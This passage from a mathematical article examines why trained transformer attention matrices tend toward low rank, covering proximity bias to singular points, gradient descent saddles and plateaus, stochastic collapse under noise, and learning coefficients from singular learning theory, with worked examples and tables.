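With one token, the output is (Vx)(xᵀSx), where S is now the symmetric part of A. If a = d > 1 and d′ > 1, Ribot and colleagues find no proximity bias towards the singular points, even though there are more singular points than with several tokens.

If a > 1 and 2a < d, there is proximity bias towards certain layers where S has rank 2a − 1, one below its maximum. The mechanism is the same as for one output. S can have at most a eigenvalues of each sign. For example, let d = 5 and a = 2, and let the target have S = diag(5, 4, 1, 0.5, −3). If we keep V at its true value, the closest permitted matrix is diag(5, 4, 0, 0, −3). It already has the maximum of two positive eigenvalues, and adding a second negative one would not improve the fit because the target's remaining eigenvalues are positive. Nearby targets have the same pattern of signs, so their best fits also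 have an S of rank 3 instead of 4.

The attention matrix A again keeps its full rank. If A had rank 1, S would have at most one positive eigenvalue, so two positive eigenvalues require A to have rank 2, the maximum for this head. In both exceptions that Ribot and colleagues identify, then, a symmetric matrix loses rank while A keeps its full rank.

In wider single-token heads, a lower-rank A can be enough for a whole region of targets, but only because different matrices A can give the same function. With d = a = 2, the quadratic form x₁x₂ comes from both a rank-1 matrix with a single nonzero entry and the symmetric rank-2 matrix with ½ in both off-diagonal positions. Every form with one positive and one negative eigenvalue also has a rank-1 version. The rank-1 submodel therefore has the same dimension as the model class, and the fit doesn't favor the lower-rank version.

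### Softmax and the training experiment

The theorems of Ribot and colleagues do not cover softmax, but the dimension count still applies if the training inputs are numerous and varied enough to distinguish all nearby layers. A softmax layer with V nonzero and an attention matrix of rank s < a can move both ways in d² + dd′ independent directions. The set of such layers with a given s has dimension 2sd − s² + dd′. The difference is again (d − s)², so the set of lists of desired outputs that have a rank-deficient local best fit has zero volume.

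For a = d′ = 1, softmax also removes the symmetry between k and v that caused the exception. The layers with parallel k and v are smooth points and form a lower-dimensional set, so there can't be proximity bias towards them.

Ribot and colleagues compared the two kinds of attention in a small training experiment, with d = t = 2 and a = d′ = 1. The target was a lightning-style function with a unit vector q and a matrix S with eigenvalues 1 and 0.2. For both models, they drew 512 Gaussian inputs and computed the outputs from this target. Each run started with the correct q and an S with eigenvalues 1 and −0.05. They then trained k, q and v on squared loss for 500 steps with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent.

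Over 30 runs, the ratio of the smaller to the larger singular value of S fell quickly to zero with lightning attention, as expected from the theorem, and fell more slowly with softmax.

The lightning runs confirm that training can reach the edge from a nearby starting point, where the ratio is already 0.05 and the angle between k and v is about 25°. They don't show whether training would also make k and v parallel from a distant starting point. They also provide no evidence about the rank of A, because it can't exceed 1 in this set-up.

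The fall under softmax needs an explanation other than proximity bias. It may come from the target, in which the same feature dominates both where to attend and what to pass on. A softmax head might align k and v because that fits this target best. Runs on a target with eigenvalues 1 and −0.2 would help test this, because lightning attention can represent that target exactly without aligning k and v. Ribot and colleagues describe runs on only one kind of target.

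### Approximate rank and structured targets

The no-bias theorems are about exact rank, but trained heads are only approximately rank-deficient. A full-rank best fit can still have small singular values. The calculation for random matrices suggests that it usually won't, but that calculation uses a random target and measures distance between matrices, not between the functions that heads compute.

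Real targets have structure, which can produce low rank without any proximity bias. For example, let d = a = 2 and d′ = 1, and let the desired output for a token x be x₁ Σ_y (y₁² + 0.2y₂²). The head's output is x₁ Σ_y (vᵀy)(a₁ᵀy) + x₂ Σ_y (vᵀy)(a₂ᵀy), where a₁ and a₂ are the columns of A. If we measure distance by the squared coefficients of the two quadratic forms, the error has one part for each column. Setting a₂ = 0 makes the second part vanish without restricting the first. The best fit therefore has an attention matrix of rank 1, although the cap allows rank 2.

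This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a typical small change to the target makes the output depend on x₂ as well and raises the rank of the best fit to 2. But a small change adds only a small column, so a whole region of targets has best fits that are nearly rank 1. These fits are nearly rank 1 because their targets depend mostly on one feature of x, not because rank-1 layers are singular.

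The inputs can have a similar effect. The theorems need a distance that separates all functions in the space, and the data would not provide one if all tokens lay in a 30-dimensional subspace. An attention matrix of rank 30 could then reproduce the output of any head with a = 64 on those tokens, so some of the best fits would be rank-deficient and others would have full rank but exactly the same outputs on the data. For real tokens, leaving out directions that they rarely point in can add very little error.

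The theorems also cover only one layer with one head. A skip connection makes no difference for a single layer, since the Voronoi cells shift along with the model class. With several heads, each head in a local best fit must itself be a local best fit to the residual left by the others. That residual depends on the other heads, so it may not be a typical target. Stacked layers are harder to analyze, because later layers transform the directions in which an earlier one can move.

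### Other losses

Ribot and colleagues note that their framework extends to differentiable losses whose gradient in function space vanishes only at the target. Squared loss is one of these when there are enough general training inputs. Under other error measures, a smooth point can have a full-dimensional Voronoi cell, as a cusp can. *Voronoi diagrams of algebraic varieties under polyhedral norms* (2022) shows that, for distances whose unit ball has flat faces, this happens only if the set is tangent to one of those faces at that point.

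If distance means the larger of the horizontal and vertical differences, a single point on a smooth curve can be the nearest point to a whole wedge of targets. On the parabola y = x², the vertex is nearest to every target (u, −c) with c > 0 and |u| ≤ c. The vertical difference between the target and a point (x, x²) is c + x², which is smallest at x = 0. The horizontal difference there is |u|, which is at most c, so the distance is c. If training minimised the worst error instead of the average squared error, a preference for particular functions could therefore arise without any singular point.

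With a penalty on the weights, a rank-deficient layer can minimise the penalised loss even though it isn't the nearest point to the target. Raising the rank of B by adding tuvᵀ lowers the squared distance by 2tσ − t², but a penalty that grows in proportion to t can cancel this gain if σ is small.

With cross-entropy loss, a best fit may not exist. Suppose a network gives the correct answer the highest score on every training example and can multiply all its scores by a constant. Increasing the constant always lowers the loss, so no function in the model class attains the minimum. The theorems on proximity bias don't apply in this case because there is no nearest point. The remaining question is which functions training approaches as the scores grow, and whether those functions have low rank.

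## Gradient descent near rank-deficient weights

The layer that best fits a typical target has full rank, but training may not end at the best fit. Premise 3, read as a claim about training dynamics, holds if training runs tend to end at or near singular points.

### Critical points and plateaus

A critical point is a weight setting where the gradient of the loss is zero. It is a local minimum if no nearby setting has a lower loss, and a saddle if some nearby settings have a lower loss and others a higher one. A plateau is a stretch of training during which the loss hardly changes.

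The model f(x) = kqx, fitted to a target with slope 1, has loss ½(kq − 1)². The gradient is (kq − 1)(q, k), which is zero at the minima, where kq = 1 and the loss is 0, and at the origin, where the loss is ½. Moving from the origin to (ε, ε) lowers the loss and moving to (ε, −ε) raises it, so the origin is a saddle. A run that starts near it, at k = q = 0.001, has an initial gradient of length only 0.0014, so its loss stays on a plateau near ½ for a long time before falling to zero. The functions in this model form a straight line, which has no singular points, so saddles and plateaus can occur without any singular point in the model class.

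### Rows that stay at zero

Write k_i and q_i for the i-th rows of K and Q, as column vectors. The attention matrix A = KᵀQ is then the sum of the matrices k_iq_iᵀ, each of rank at most 1. Let G be the d × d matrix of derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of A. By the chain rule, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η replaces the two rows by

k_i − ηGq_i and q_i − ηGᵀk_i.

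If both rows are zero, they stay zero, whatever the data, batch or learning rate. Adam also leaves them at zero, because it only rescales past gradients, which are all zero. From then on, the head trains like one with a − 1 rows.

Now suppose that k_i is zero but q_i is not. The product k_iq_iᵀ is still zero, so A is the same matrix as before. But the next gradient step moves k_i to −ηGq_i, which is generally nonzero, and A regains the lost rank. The two weight settings compute the same function, but gradient descent gets stuck at only one of them. Getting stuck is therefore a property of the weights, not of a point in the model class.

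Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. Under gradient flow, K changes at the rate −QGᵀ and Q at the rate −KG, so

d/dt (KKᵀ) = −QGᵀKᵀ − KGQᵀ = d/dt (QQᵀ).

Gradient flow keeps the a × a matrix KKᵀ − QQᵀ constant throughout training. If the i-th rows of K and Q are both zero, the i-th row of this matrix is also zero. With random initial weights, the matrix is invertible with probability one, so it has no zero row. Gradient flow from a random start therefore never reaches a point where K and Q have a zero row in the same position.

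When a < d, a gradient trajectory almost never reaches a rank-deficient A in finite time. A can lose rank only if K or Q does, and an a × d matrix loses rank only when it satisfies d − a + 1 independent conditions, or 449 for d = 512 and a = 64. A trajectory has only one free parameter, time, so almost every trajectory misses these matrices.

Nurisso and colleagues proved the corresponding result for ReLU networks, where each hidden neuron has its own conserved quantity. Gradient flow never reconnects a group of neurons that has lost its connections to both input and output. It also can't disconnect a group in finite time, even from starting weights chosen to make disconnection possible in principle. They conclude that a network doesn't simplify itself by moving from one of these singularities to the next. In their experiments on a small medical data set, networks with 20 hidden neurons kept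 all of them active when trained without a penalty. With a penalty designed to favor disconnection, about 18 of the 20 became inactive.

Real training takes finite steps, and a finite step can land exactly on an exceptional point. For the loss w², a learning rate of ½ sends every w to 0 in a single step. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks*, proved that for almost all learning rates, a gradient descent step never moves a set of weights with positive volume into a set with zero volume. Their theorem covers softmax attention layers and mini-batches, provided the loss is analytic, but it doesn't cover Adam. The weights that give a rank-deficient A have zero volume, so a gradient descent run from random weights has probability zero of landing on them after any finite number of steps.

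The weights can therefore become exactly rank-deficient only in the limit of infinitely long training, so a claim that training is biased toward rank deficiency has to be about how close the weights get to it.

### Submodels as critical points

If a head with a − 1 rows is at a critical point of its loss, adding a zero row to both K and Q produces a wider head that is also at a critical point. The gradient is zero for the new rows and stays zero for the old ones.

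Shahverdi and colleagues use this argument for fully connected networks whose activation function is zero at zero. If a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, the gradient of the large network is the gradient of the smaller network padded with zeros. Critical points of this kind therefore exist for an open set of targets, so a randomly drawn target has one with positive probability. They call such a set of weights critically exposed and offer it as a geometric explanation of why networks often end up with idle neurons.

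Some subnetworks of convolutional networks are singular points of the model class, but Shahverdi and colleagues prove that, away from the zero function, no lower-dimensional algebraic set of weights is critically exposed. They cite 2020 experiments by Blumenfeld and colleagues, in which convolutional networks that started with almost all weights at zero recovered and learned well. Singular points and degenerate parameters go together in fully connected networks, but in convolutional networks a singular point can occur without a degenerate parameter, and it then doesn't impede training in this way.

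*Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) studies fully connected networks whose activation is a power z^r. Its critical points are those of the parametrisation, meaning weights with more degenerate directions than usual. If r is large enough, the extra degeneracy occurs exactly where some neuron is idle or has incoming weights proportional to those of another neuron in its layer. For one hidden layer with at most ten neurons and at most ten outputs, r has to be above 810. Similarly, when a < d, the attention matrices K and Q have extra degeneracy exactly where A is rank-deficient, but this requires no condition like the one on r.

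The gradient has no component along a degenerate direction, which Kohn and colleagues see as an indication of implicit bias. Having more of these directions restricts how the weights can move, but it doesn't push them towards the degenerate point, and Kohn and colleagues say that their analysis is not dynamical.

#### Minimum or saddle

Shahverdi and colleagues leave open whether their critical points are minima or saddles. Ribot and colleagues mostly answer this question for networks with one hidden layer. A smaller network is a local best fit only to targets it represents exactly. So if small changes to the weights can produce every nearby function in the model class, any of these critical points with nonzero loss must be a saddle.

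The condition on small changes matters for ReLU. A ReLU neuron whose input is negative on every training example outputs zero and receives no gradient, and small changes to its weights don't change this. The network's weights can therefore be at a local minimum even though activating the neuron would improve the fit.

For an attention head, a critical point is a saddle if k_i and q_i are zero and G is not. Let σ be the largest singular value of G, with unit vectors u and v such that uᵀGv = σ. Setting k_i = εu and q_i = −εv changes A by −ε²uvᵀ and lowers the loss by about σε². With the sign of q_i reversed, the loss rises by about the same amount instead. A critical point where only one of the two rows is zero is also a saddle when G is nonzero.

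G is zero only if no small change to A would lower the loss to first order, even a change that takes A over the rank cap. For lightning attention with several tokens and 1 < a ≤ d, the dimension count in the previous section shows that, apart from the zero function, rank-deficient critical points with G = 0 exist only for a set of targets with zero volume.

Near one of these saddles, k_i and q_i grow roughly like e^(σt), so a run that starts at distance ε takes a time of about ln(1/ε)/σ to escape, and this delay is the plateau. Amari, Park and Ozeki described plateaus near singularities in 2006. Nurisso and colleagues say that line of work analysed gradient descent in simplified settings, and they cite later work in which skip connections reduced the number of singularities. Skip connections don't remove the saddles described here, because the gradient of k_i is still Gq_i when the layer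 adds its input to its output.

Gradient descent also avoids converging to saddles from almost all starting points, according to a 2019 theorem by Lee and colleagues that Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar cite. The original proof assumed small steps and a smoothness condition that fails, for example, for deep ReLU networks with cross-entropy loss. It used these assumptions to show that gradient descent doesn't map sets of positive volume to sets of zero volume. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar have now proved this property for practical architectures.

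### Learning one rank at a time

Plateaus can still make a matrix nearly low-rank for much of a training run. Suppose A = KᵀQ has to match the target diag(4, 1), the loss is half the squared Frobenius distance, and K and Q start as the same small diagonal matrix. Both stay diagonal and equal, and each diagonal entry u of A follows

u′ = 2u(s − u),

where s is the corresponding entry of the target. Growth is proportional to u at first, so a very small entry takes a long time to become visible. The solution is an S-shaped curve that reaches half its final height at t = ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s). From u₀ = 10⁻⁶, this happens at about t = 1.9 for s = 4 and t = 6.9 for s = 1.

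| Time | Entry with s = 4 | Entry with s = 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 8.50 |
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.00001 | 8.49 |
| 2 | 2.76 | 0.00005 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.003 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 4.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Around t = 4, A is nearly diag(4, 0), the best rank-1 fit to the target, and the loss is on a second plateau. The weights are then close to a saddle where K and Q each have a zero row. By t = 10, the run has also learned the second entry, and A has full rank.

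The low rank lasts only if training stops before the smaller entries grow. A third entry with s = 0.01 would reach half its final value only at about t = 460, so it would still be near zero in a run that ended at t = 100. The effect also weakens with larger initial weights. If both entries start at 0.1, the second has reached about a third of its final value when the first reaches 90%.

In this example a = d = 2, so the matrices A form the whole space of 2 × 2 matrices. Because this space has no singular points, the stepwise growth comes from the parametrisation alone.

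*Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this for transformers with softmax attention and several layers. The proof assumes that all attention weight matrices are diagonal, start at a very small scale α, and are the only weights trained, by gradient flow. Training then proceeds in stages. In each stage, the weights stay near a saddle and the loss plateaus for a time proportional to ln(1/α), and then the loss drops within a time that doesn't depend on α. Each stage increases the rank of at most one query-key or value-output product, across all heads and layers, by at most one.

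The proof assumes that no two entries become active at the same moment and that each stage ends at a strict local minimum for the entries active so far. The second assumption can fail for cross-entropy loss, because the weights may grow without bound.

Their experiments dropped most of these restrictions. They trained vision transformers on three image data sets and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, with Adam, cross-entropy and ordinary weight matrices. They tracked the stable rank of the change in A since the start of training, rather than that of A itself. It rose gradually and ended low compared with that of the initial matrix. In a six-layer vision transformer with a = 128, smaller initial weights lowered the final stable rank further. The change reached a higher rank on ImageNet than on the smaller CIFAR-10, which suggests that the data affect how far the rank grows.

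A low-rank change doesn't make the trained matrix low-rank, because strengthening a few directions leaves most of the other singular values about as large as before. Boix-Adserà and colleagues make the same distinction, and cite a 2023 study that found that transformer weights trained from the usual initialisation were not low-rank.

This also reconciles two observations that seem to conflict. Cao and colleagues saw the stable rank of whole weight matrices fall early in training, while Boix-Adserà and colleagues saw the stable rank of the change in those matrices rise. Adding a few strong directions to a random matrix would produce both. Gradual rank increase can therefore help explain the moderately low stable ranks of trained heads, but it doesn't explain why the remaining singular values would vanish.

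### When noise turns a saddle into an attractor

The results so far mostly ignore the randomness of mini-batches. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) showed that this randomness can make training converge to a saddle or even a local maximum of the loss.

The mechanism requires an invariant set, meaning a set of weights that stochastic gradient descent never leaves after entering. Weights with k_i = q_i = 0 form such a set. So do weights with k_i = k_j and q_i = q_j for two different rows i and j of K and Q, and these also reduce the rank of A. Both sets come from symmetries, since flipping the signs of k_i and q_i together leaves A unchanged, as does swapping (k_i, q_i) with (k_j, q_j). Chen and colleagues expected much of their theory to apply to transformers, which they left out for simplicity.

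On an invariant set, the gradient of each training example points along the set, so no gradient noise pushes the weights off it. Close to the set, the noise that could do so is proportional to the distance from the set, and this pulls a typical run inwards. Suppose each step multiplies the distance by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the expected distance grows. But one step of each kind multiplies the distance by 0.9, so after 50 of each it is about half a percent of its starting value.

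For a single weight θ with the invariant set θ = 0, Chen and colleagues obtain the condition

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0,

where L is the loss and D measures the strength of the noise, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. At a minimum the first term is positive and the condition holds anyway. At a maximum or saddle it is negative, but enough noise outweighs it. Their first example has the loss ¼(θ² − μ)², with minima at ±√μ and a local maximum at 0. If the noise in each step has standard deviation ζ times θ (per square root of unit time), small ζ leaves the runs near the two minima. Once ζ exceeds √(2μ), all runs collapse to the maximum at 0.

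The same can happen to the singular values in the toy problem above. Chen and colleagues analyse a two-layer linear network under the assumptions that its inputs are uncorrelated, the noise is related to the covariance of inputs and outputs, the two layers start out balanced, and their singular directions already match the data. Each singular value then follows u′ = 2u(s − u) with added noise. A singular value collapses to zero if

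s < ηζ²/2,

where ζ is now the amplitude of the gradient noise. With ηζ²/2 = 2, the entry with s = 1 never grows, and the one with s = 4 fluctuates around an average of 2. In this model, noise lowers every singular value by the same amount on average and removes those that would become negative. A nuclear-norm penalty has a similar effect.

This low rank lasts as long as the noise does. If the learning rate drops to a tenth, the threshold falls from 2 to 0.2, and the entry with s = 1 starts to grow again. But a first phase of 20 time units shrinks that entry by a factor of about e⁴⁰, and growing back takes about 25 time units. At the lower learning rate, this is more than twelve times as many steps as the first phase, so training may well end before the entry recovers. Practical schedules usually lower the learning rate towards the end, so any lasting collapse would depend on this slow regrowth.

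The conservation law doesn't rule out such a collapse, because it holds exactly only for gradient flow. For a single pair of numbers k and q, one step with gradient G gives

k² − q² → (1 − η²G²)(k² − q²).

The first-order terms cancel, but the second-order term shrinks the difference if the steps are small. Noise keeps the gradient G from settling at zero, so the shrinking continues and can, over many steps, gradually remove the difference that kept the weights away from rank deficiency.

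#### Experiments on image classifiers

Chen and colleagues trained the convolutional networks VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on small images and looked for neurons that had vanished or become duplicates. They counted a neuron as vanished if the norm of its weights was below 10% of the largest in the layer, and two neurons as identical if their weights differed by less than 10% of their norms. After training, many layers contained large groups of nearly identical neurons. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons, as the theory predicts. Changing the batch size had a more complicated effect, although the condition depends only on the ratio between learning rate and batch size.

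They also varied how long they trained at a learning rate of 0.1 before dropping it to 0.01. Loss and accuracy had levelled off after 10,000 steps, but training longer at the high rate still reduced the number of independent neurons and raised the final test accuracy. This is good evidence that noise keeps simplifying these networks after the loss has stopped improving.

#### Whether attention heads would collapse

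The experiments contain no attention layers, and there is a reason to doubt that the effect carries over at full strength. The pull towards the invariant set in the coin-toss example comes from noise along the line to the set. Noise in other directions pushes the weights away from it. If the noise is equally strong in m independent directions, with standard deviation ζ times the distance in each, its total effect on the logarithm of the distance is a drift of

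(m − 2)ζ²/2.

For m = 1 this is an inward pull of ζ²/2, but for any m above 2 it is an outward push. The rows k_i and q_i together have 2d entries, so m would be 1,024 for d = 512. The noise in real heads is surely not equal in all directions, since real tokens concentrate on some directions more than others, but a head would collapse only if its noise were concentrated in very few directions. The linear model of Chen and colleagues assumes such concentrated noise.

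The spectra of trained heads don't look like the result of a strong collapse either. A strong collapse would leave a group of singular values far below the rest. In the pretrained language models that Lee and others examined, the singular values instead decline gradually, and the smallest ones stay well above zero. Weaker noise could still have slowed the growth of the small singular values without removing them.

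Shahverdi and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues for the claim that critical points are local attractors once training is noisy, but they leave out two conditions. The critical point has to lie in an invariant set, and the noise near that set has to be strong enough and point in the right directions.

### Training A as a single matrix

The saddles, the stepwise growth and the collapse all involve the product KᵀQ. One way to test whether they depend on this product is to train A directly as one d × d matrix. When a = d, this leaves the model class unchanged. (When a < d, it also removes the cap on the rank.)

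When A is trained directly in the toy problem, each entry follows u′ = s − u. Both entries reach half their final value at t = 0.69, the plateaus disappear, and A is never close to rank 1. With separate keys and queries, the equation becomes u′ = (k² + q²)(s − u), so the product form acts like a learning rate that is tiny for small entries and larger for big ones. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* reports a related effect in single-layer models trained to predict the next token, where factorising the weights rescales the relative learning rates of the query-key and output-value parts. When the query-key part learns faster, attention concentrates more on the relevant tokens, at a similar training loss.

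If the value weights are also trained, a plateau returns, but rank no longer grows in steps. For example, when V is a single number v and the loss is half the squared distance from vA to diag(4, 1), A changes near zero at the rate v · diag(4, 1). Its two diagonal entries therefore grow together in the ratio 4 to 1. The loss plateaus once and then drops once, as A goes to a matrix of rank 2.

Much of the recent theory of linear attention merges keys and queries into a single matrix A. *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* (2025) trains A and one output matrix, while *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) sets the value matrix to the identity. With fixed values, the output is linear in A and the squared loss is convex, so there are no saddles. These models are tractable, but they leave out the mechanism that makes A pass through low ranks.

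Direct comparisons of merged and separate weights give mixed results. According to *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that the two forms can produce markedly different learning trajectories in linear attention. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) compared them on a regression task and found similar training dynamics when data were scarce, though separate weights ended with lower error on new examples. With plenty of data, both forms reached a similar diagonal matrix, the optimal solution.

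The scale of the initial weights may explain part of the disagreement. If k² + q² starts near 1 and changes little, the equations for separate weights and for a merged matrix are almost the same. Only small initial weights make them clearly different. The advantage of separate weights on scarce data also isn't clear evidence of a preference for low rank, since the optimal matrix in that task is diagonal and doesn't need to have low rank.

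Merging would remove stochastic collapse as well. The noise would then act on A itself and wouldn't fade as a singular value approaches zero, so a rank-deficient A would no longer be part of an invariant set. But with a = d and both A and V trainable, merging doesn't change the singular points of the lightning model class.

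## The Bayesian preference for singular parameters

Attention layers could also have low rank because far more weight settings lie near rank-deficient layers than near other layers that fit equally well. A method that picks well-fitting weights at random would then usually find a rank-deficient layer. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, which Henry and colleagues rely on, makes this idea precise for Bayesian learning.

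### Free energy and the learning coefficient

Bayesian learning starts from a prior, a probability density over the weights. It multiplies the prior by the probability that each weight setting assigns to the n training samples, then rescales the product to get the posterior. If L(w) is the average negative log-probability per sample, the product before rescaling is the prior times e^(−nL(w)). The free energy F of a region of weight space is the negative logarithm of the integral of this product over the region. A region whose free energy is 3 lower than another's is about 20 times as probable under the posterior.

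Watanabe's theorem, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains for mathematicians, gives the free energy for large n as

F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

up to a term that stays bounded. Here L is the lowest loss in the region, λ is its learning coefficient, and the multiplicity m is a whole number, usually 1.

The volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum scales as ε^λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1) for small ε, so the coefficient λ mainly determines how fast that volume shrinks. With n samples, weights whose losses differ by less than 1/n are hard to tell apart, so the relevant volume is the one at ε = 1/n. This is about n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is λ log n. If the data determine all N weights of a model, the near-optimal weights fill an ellipsoid of radius about √ε and volume about ε^(N/2), so λ = N/2. A weight with no effect on the loss contributes nothing to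 λ, and one along which the loss rises as the fourth power contributes ¼ instead of ½.

The theorem assumes that the model can represent the true distribution exactly. Levine notes that in that case the expected error of the posterior's averaged prediction is also λ/n, so the posterior favours the solutions that generalise best. *Patterning* (2026) calls this preference for small λ among equally good solutions "internal model selection".

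When solutions differ in loss, the formula describes a trade-off between loss and λ. Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.001 higher than a complex one and a λ lower by 0.5. The simple solution has the lower free energy while 0.001n < 0.5 log n, or up to about 4,200 samples. At 1,000 samples the odds are about 12 to 1 in its favor, and at 10,000 they are about 220 to 1 against it. These figures omit the bounded terms, where a difference of 1 would move the crossover to about 5,300. For this reason, *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) treats crossovers at large n as more reliable.

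Since n grows much faster than log n, the Bayesian preference always favors the better fit with enough data. Degeneracy therefore matters only between solutions whose losses are equal or nearly equal, so the theory doesn't support an attraction to singular parameters "whatever the data".

### One key and one query

The model f(x) = kqx with target zero has, up to a constant factor, the loss k²q². Levine works through the same loss. Within the square where k and q both lie between −1 and 1, the share of weights with k²q² at most ε is

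√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

So λ = ½ and m = 2 for the zero target. For a target slope of 0.5, the near-optimal weights form strips around the curve kq = 0.5, and their share is proportional to √ε, without the logarithm. With ε = 0.0001, the shares are 5.6% for the zero target and 0.7% for the slope of 0.5. With ε = 10⁻⁸, they are 0.10% and 0.007%. Reducing ε by a factor of 10,000 therefore raises the ratio between the two shares only from 8 to 15.

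The logarithm arises because the two lines of optimal weights, k = 0 and q = 0, cross at the origin. The low-loss strip along the k-axis has width 2√ε/|k|, so it widens towards the crossing, and the stretch from k = 0.01 to 0.1 has the same area as the stretch from 0.1 to 1. The extra volume comes from the parametrisation, since this model class has no singular points.

### Products of matrices

Now let K and Q be 2 × 2 matrices, with eight weights in total, and let the data distinguish all values of A = KᵀQ. If the target is A = 0, one solution is K = 0 with any Q, which imposes four conditions on the weights. In another solution, K and Q both have rank 1, and the columns of K are perpendicular to those of Q. Such pairs form a five-dimensional set, so this solution imposes only three conditions. The volume near this set shrinks like ε^(3/2), so λ = 3/2.

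A rank-1 target imposes four conditions, which can be met with K of rank 1 and Q of rank 2, or the reverse. These two families of solutions meet where both matrices have rank 1, much as the axes meet in the kq model, so λ = 2 and m = 2. A rank-2 target also has λ = 2, but it has only one family of solutions, so m = 1. The Bayesian preference for rank 1 over rank 2 is therefore only a logarithmic factor.

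These values agree with a general formula that Aoyagi and Watanabe derived in 2005 for reduced-rank regression, which predicts N outputs from M inputs through H hidden units. In the form that Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, list, the main case for a target of rank r is

λ = MN/2 − (M + N − H − r)²/8,

plus 1/8 if M + N + H + r is odd, in which case m = 2. With M = N = H = 2, the formula gives 3/2, 2 and 2 for ranks 0, 1 and 2, with m = 2 only for rank 1. (Separate formulas apply when one of the sizes is large compared with the others.)

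Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetries and Singularities*, carry the formula over to the key and query weights of a softmax head. Their model is a head that attends over the nodes of a graph. All other weights are frozen, and the data come from a head of the same kind whose attention matrix has rank r. They assume that every change of A affects the attention weights, and they warn that this depends on the data and needs checking. With M = N = d and H = a, the result simplifies to

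λ = ½ [d(a + r) − ⌊(a + r)²/4⌋],

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Their proof covers the weight setting where the spare rows of K and Q are zero, and others that the matrix C turns it into. They don't compute λ where the spare rows are nonzero but cancel, and they leave a comparison with sampling to future work.

### A head of practical size

For d = 512 and a = 64, the formula gives the values below. The last column shows the largest increase in loss at which the posterior would still favor the lower rank with a billion samples, ignoring the smaller terms.

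| Rank of A | λ | Acceptable increase in loss over rank 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 30,720 | – |
| 63 | 30,496 | 0.000005 |
| 32 | 23,424 | 0.00015 |
| 1 | 16,112 | 0.0003 |

The differences in λ are large, but n is also large. If each token counts as one sample, a billion samples is small for pretraining. With a trillion, the acceptable increase in loss for rank 32 falls to 0.0000002, whereas a 0.1% rise in perplexity corresponds to an increase of 0.001. The posterior would therefore drop only directions that are almost useless for prediction, which weakens volume as an explanation for the moderate deficits in trained language models. These numbers rely on a large-sample formula and on the assumptions of Varadarajan and colleagues, which real pretraining doesn't satisfy, so only their order of magnitude is informative.

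For typical targets, this preference also fades as data accumulate. The best fit to such a target has full rank, as Ribot and colleagues showed for lightning attention, and every rank-deficient layer has a higher loss. The posterior stays near low rank as n grows only if the target is itself low-rank or extremely close to it.

*A Bayesian information criterion for singular models (2013)* points out a related circularity in using λ to choose a rank, which is that the penalty depends on the unknown true rank. A head with a = 64 that learns a rank-32 target has λ = 23,424, whereas a head with a = 32 has λ = 15,872 for the same target. The posterior still penalizes the spare capacity, but by less than the number of weights suggests.

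### Degeneracy without singular points

Going from rank a to rank a − 1 lowers λ by (d − a)/2. When a < d, this decrease is positive and rank-deficient attention matrices are also singular points of the set of permitted matrices. The geometry of the model class could therefore explain the posterior's preference in this case, but not when a = d. The set then has no singular points, yet λ still falls by ½ when the rank drops from d to d − 2, as in the 2 × 2 example.

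Conversely, a singular point can lack any preference that grows with the data. At the crossing 2σ(3x₃) in the convolutional network of Shahverdi and colleagues, neither of the two weight settings is degenerate, so each has λ = 5/2, the same as the single setting behind a typical function of that network. The second setting roughly doubles the volume. If the two settings contribute equal volumes, the free energy falls by log 2, about 0.7, however large n is. Varadarajan and colleagues make the same point about finite symmetries, which multiply the volume by a constant and leave λ unchanged.

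Even among degenerate parameters, the number of flat directions can be misleading. Kohn and colleagues connect their critical points to the theory by noting that λ is half the rank of the Jacobian if the quadratic approximation to the loss is exact, but it isn't exact at rank-deficient attention weights. When K and Q both have rank 63 in the head above, the Jacobian has rank 60,543, which would give λ ≈ 30,272. The exact value is 30,496, so using half the Jacobian rank makes the advantage over rank 64 look twice as large as it is. The difference comes from the spare rows k_i and q_i, which affect A only through their product. The loss is flat to second order when these rows change, but it still rises along most combinations of changes to them.

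Exact learning coefficients are not available for most other networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives only upper bounds at singular weight settings. Its motivation was that an earlier formula, for nonsingular weight settings, sometimes gave bounds far above the known values.

### From posteriors to gradient descent

A posterior spreads over all weights in proportion to how well they fit, whereas a training run follows one path. In the kq model with target zero, gradient flow keeps k² − q² constant, so a run that starts at k = 0.5 and q = 0.2 ends at k ≈ 0.46 and q = 0. A run reaches the crossing at the origin only if k and q start with equal magnitude. Yet the share of posterior probability near the origin slowly tends to one as n grows.

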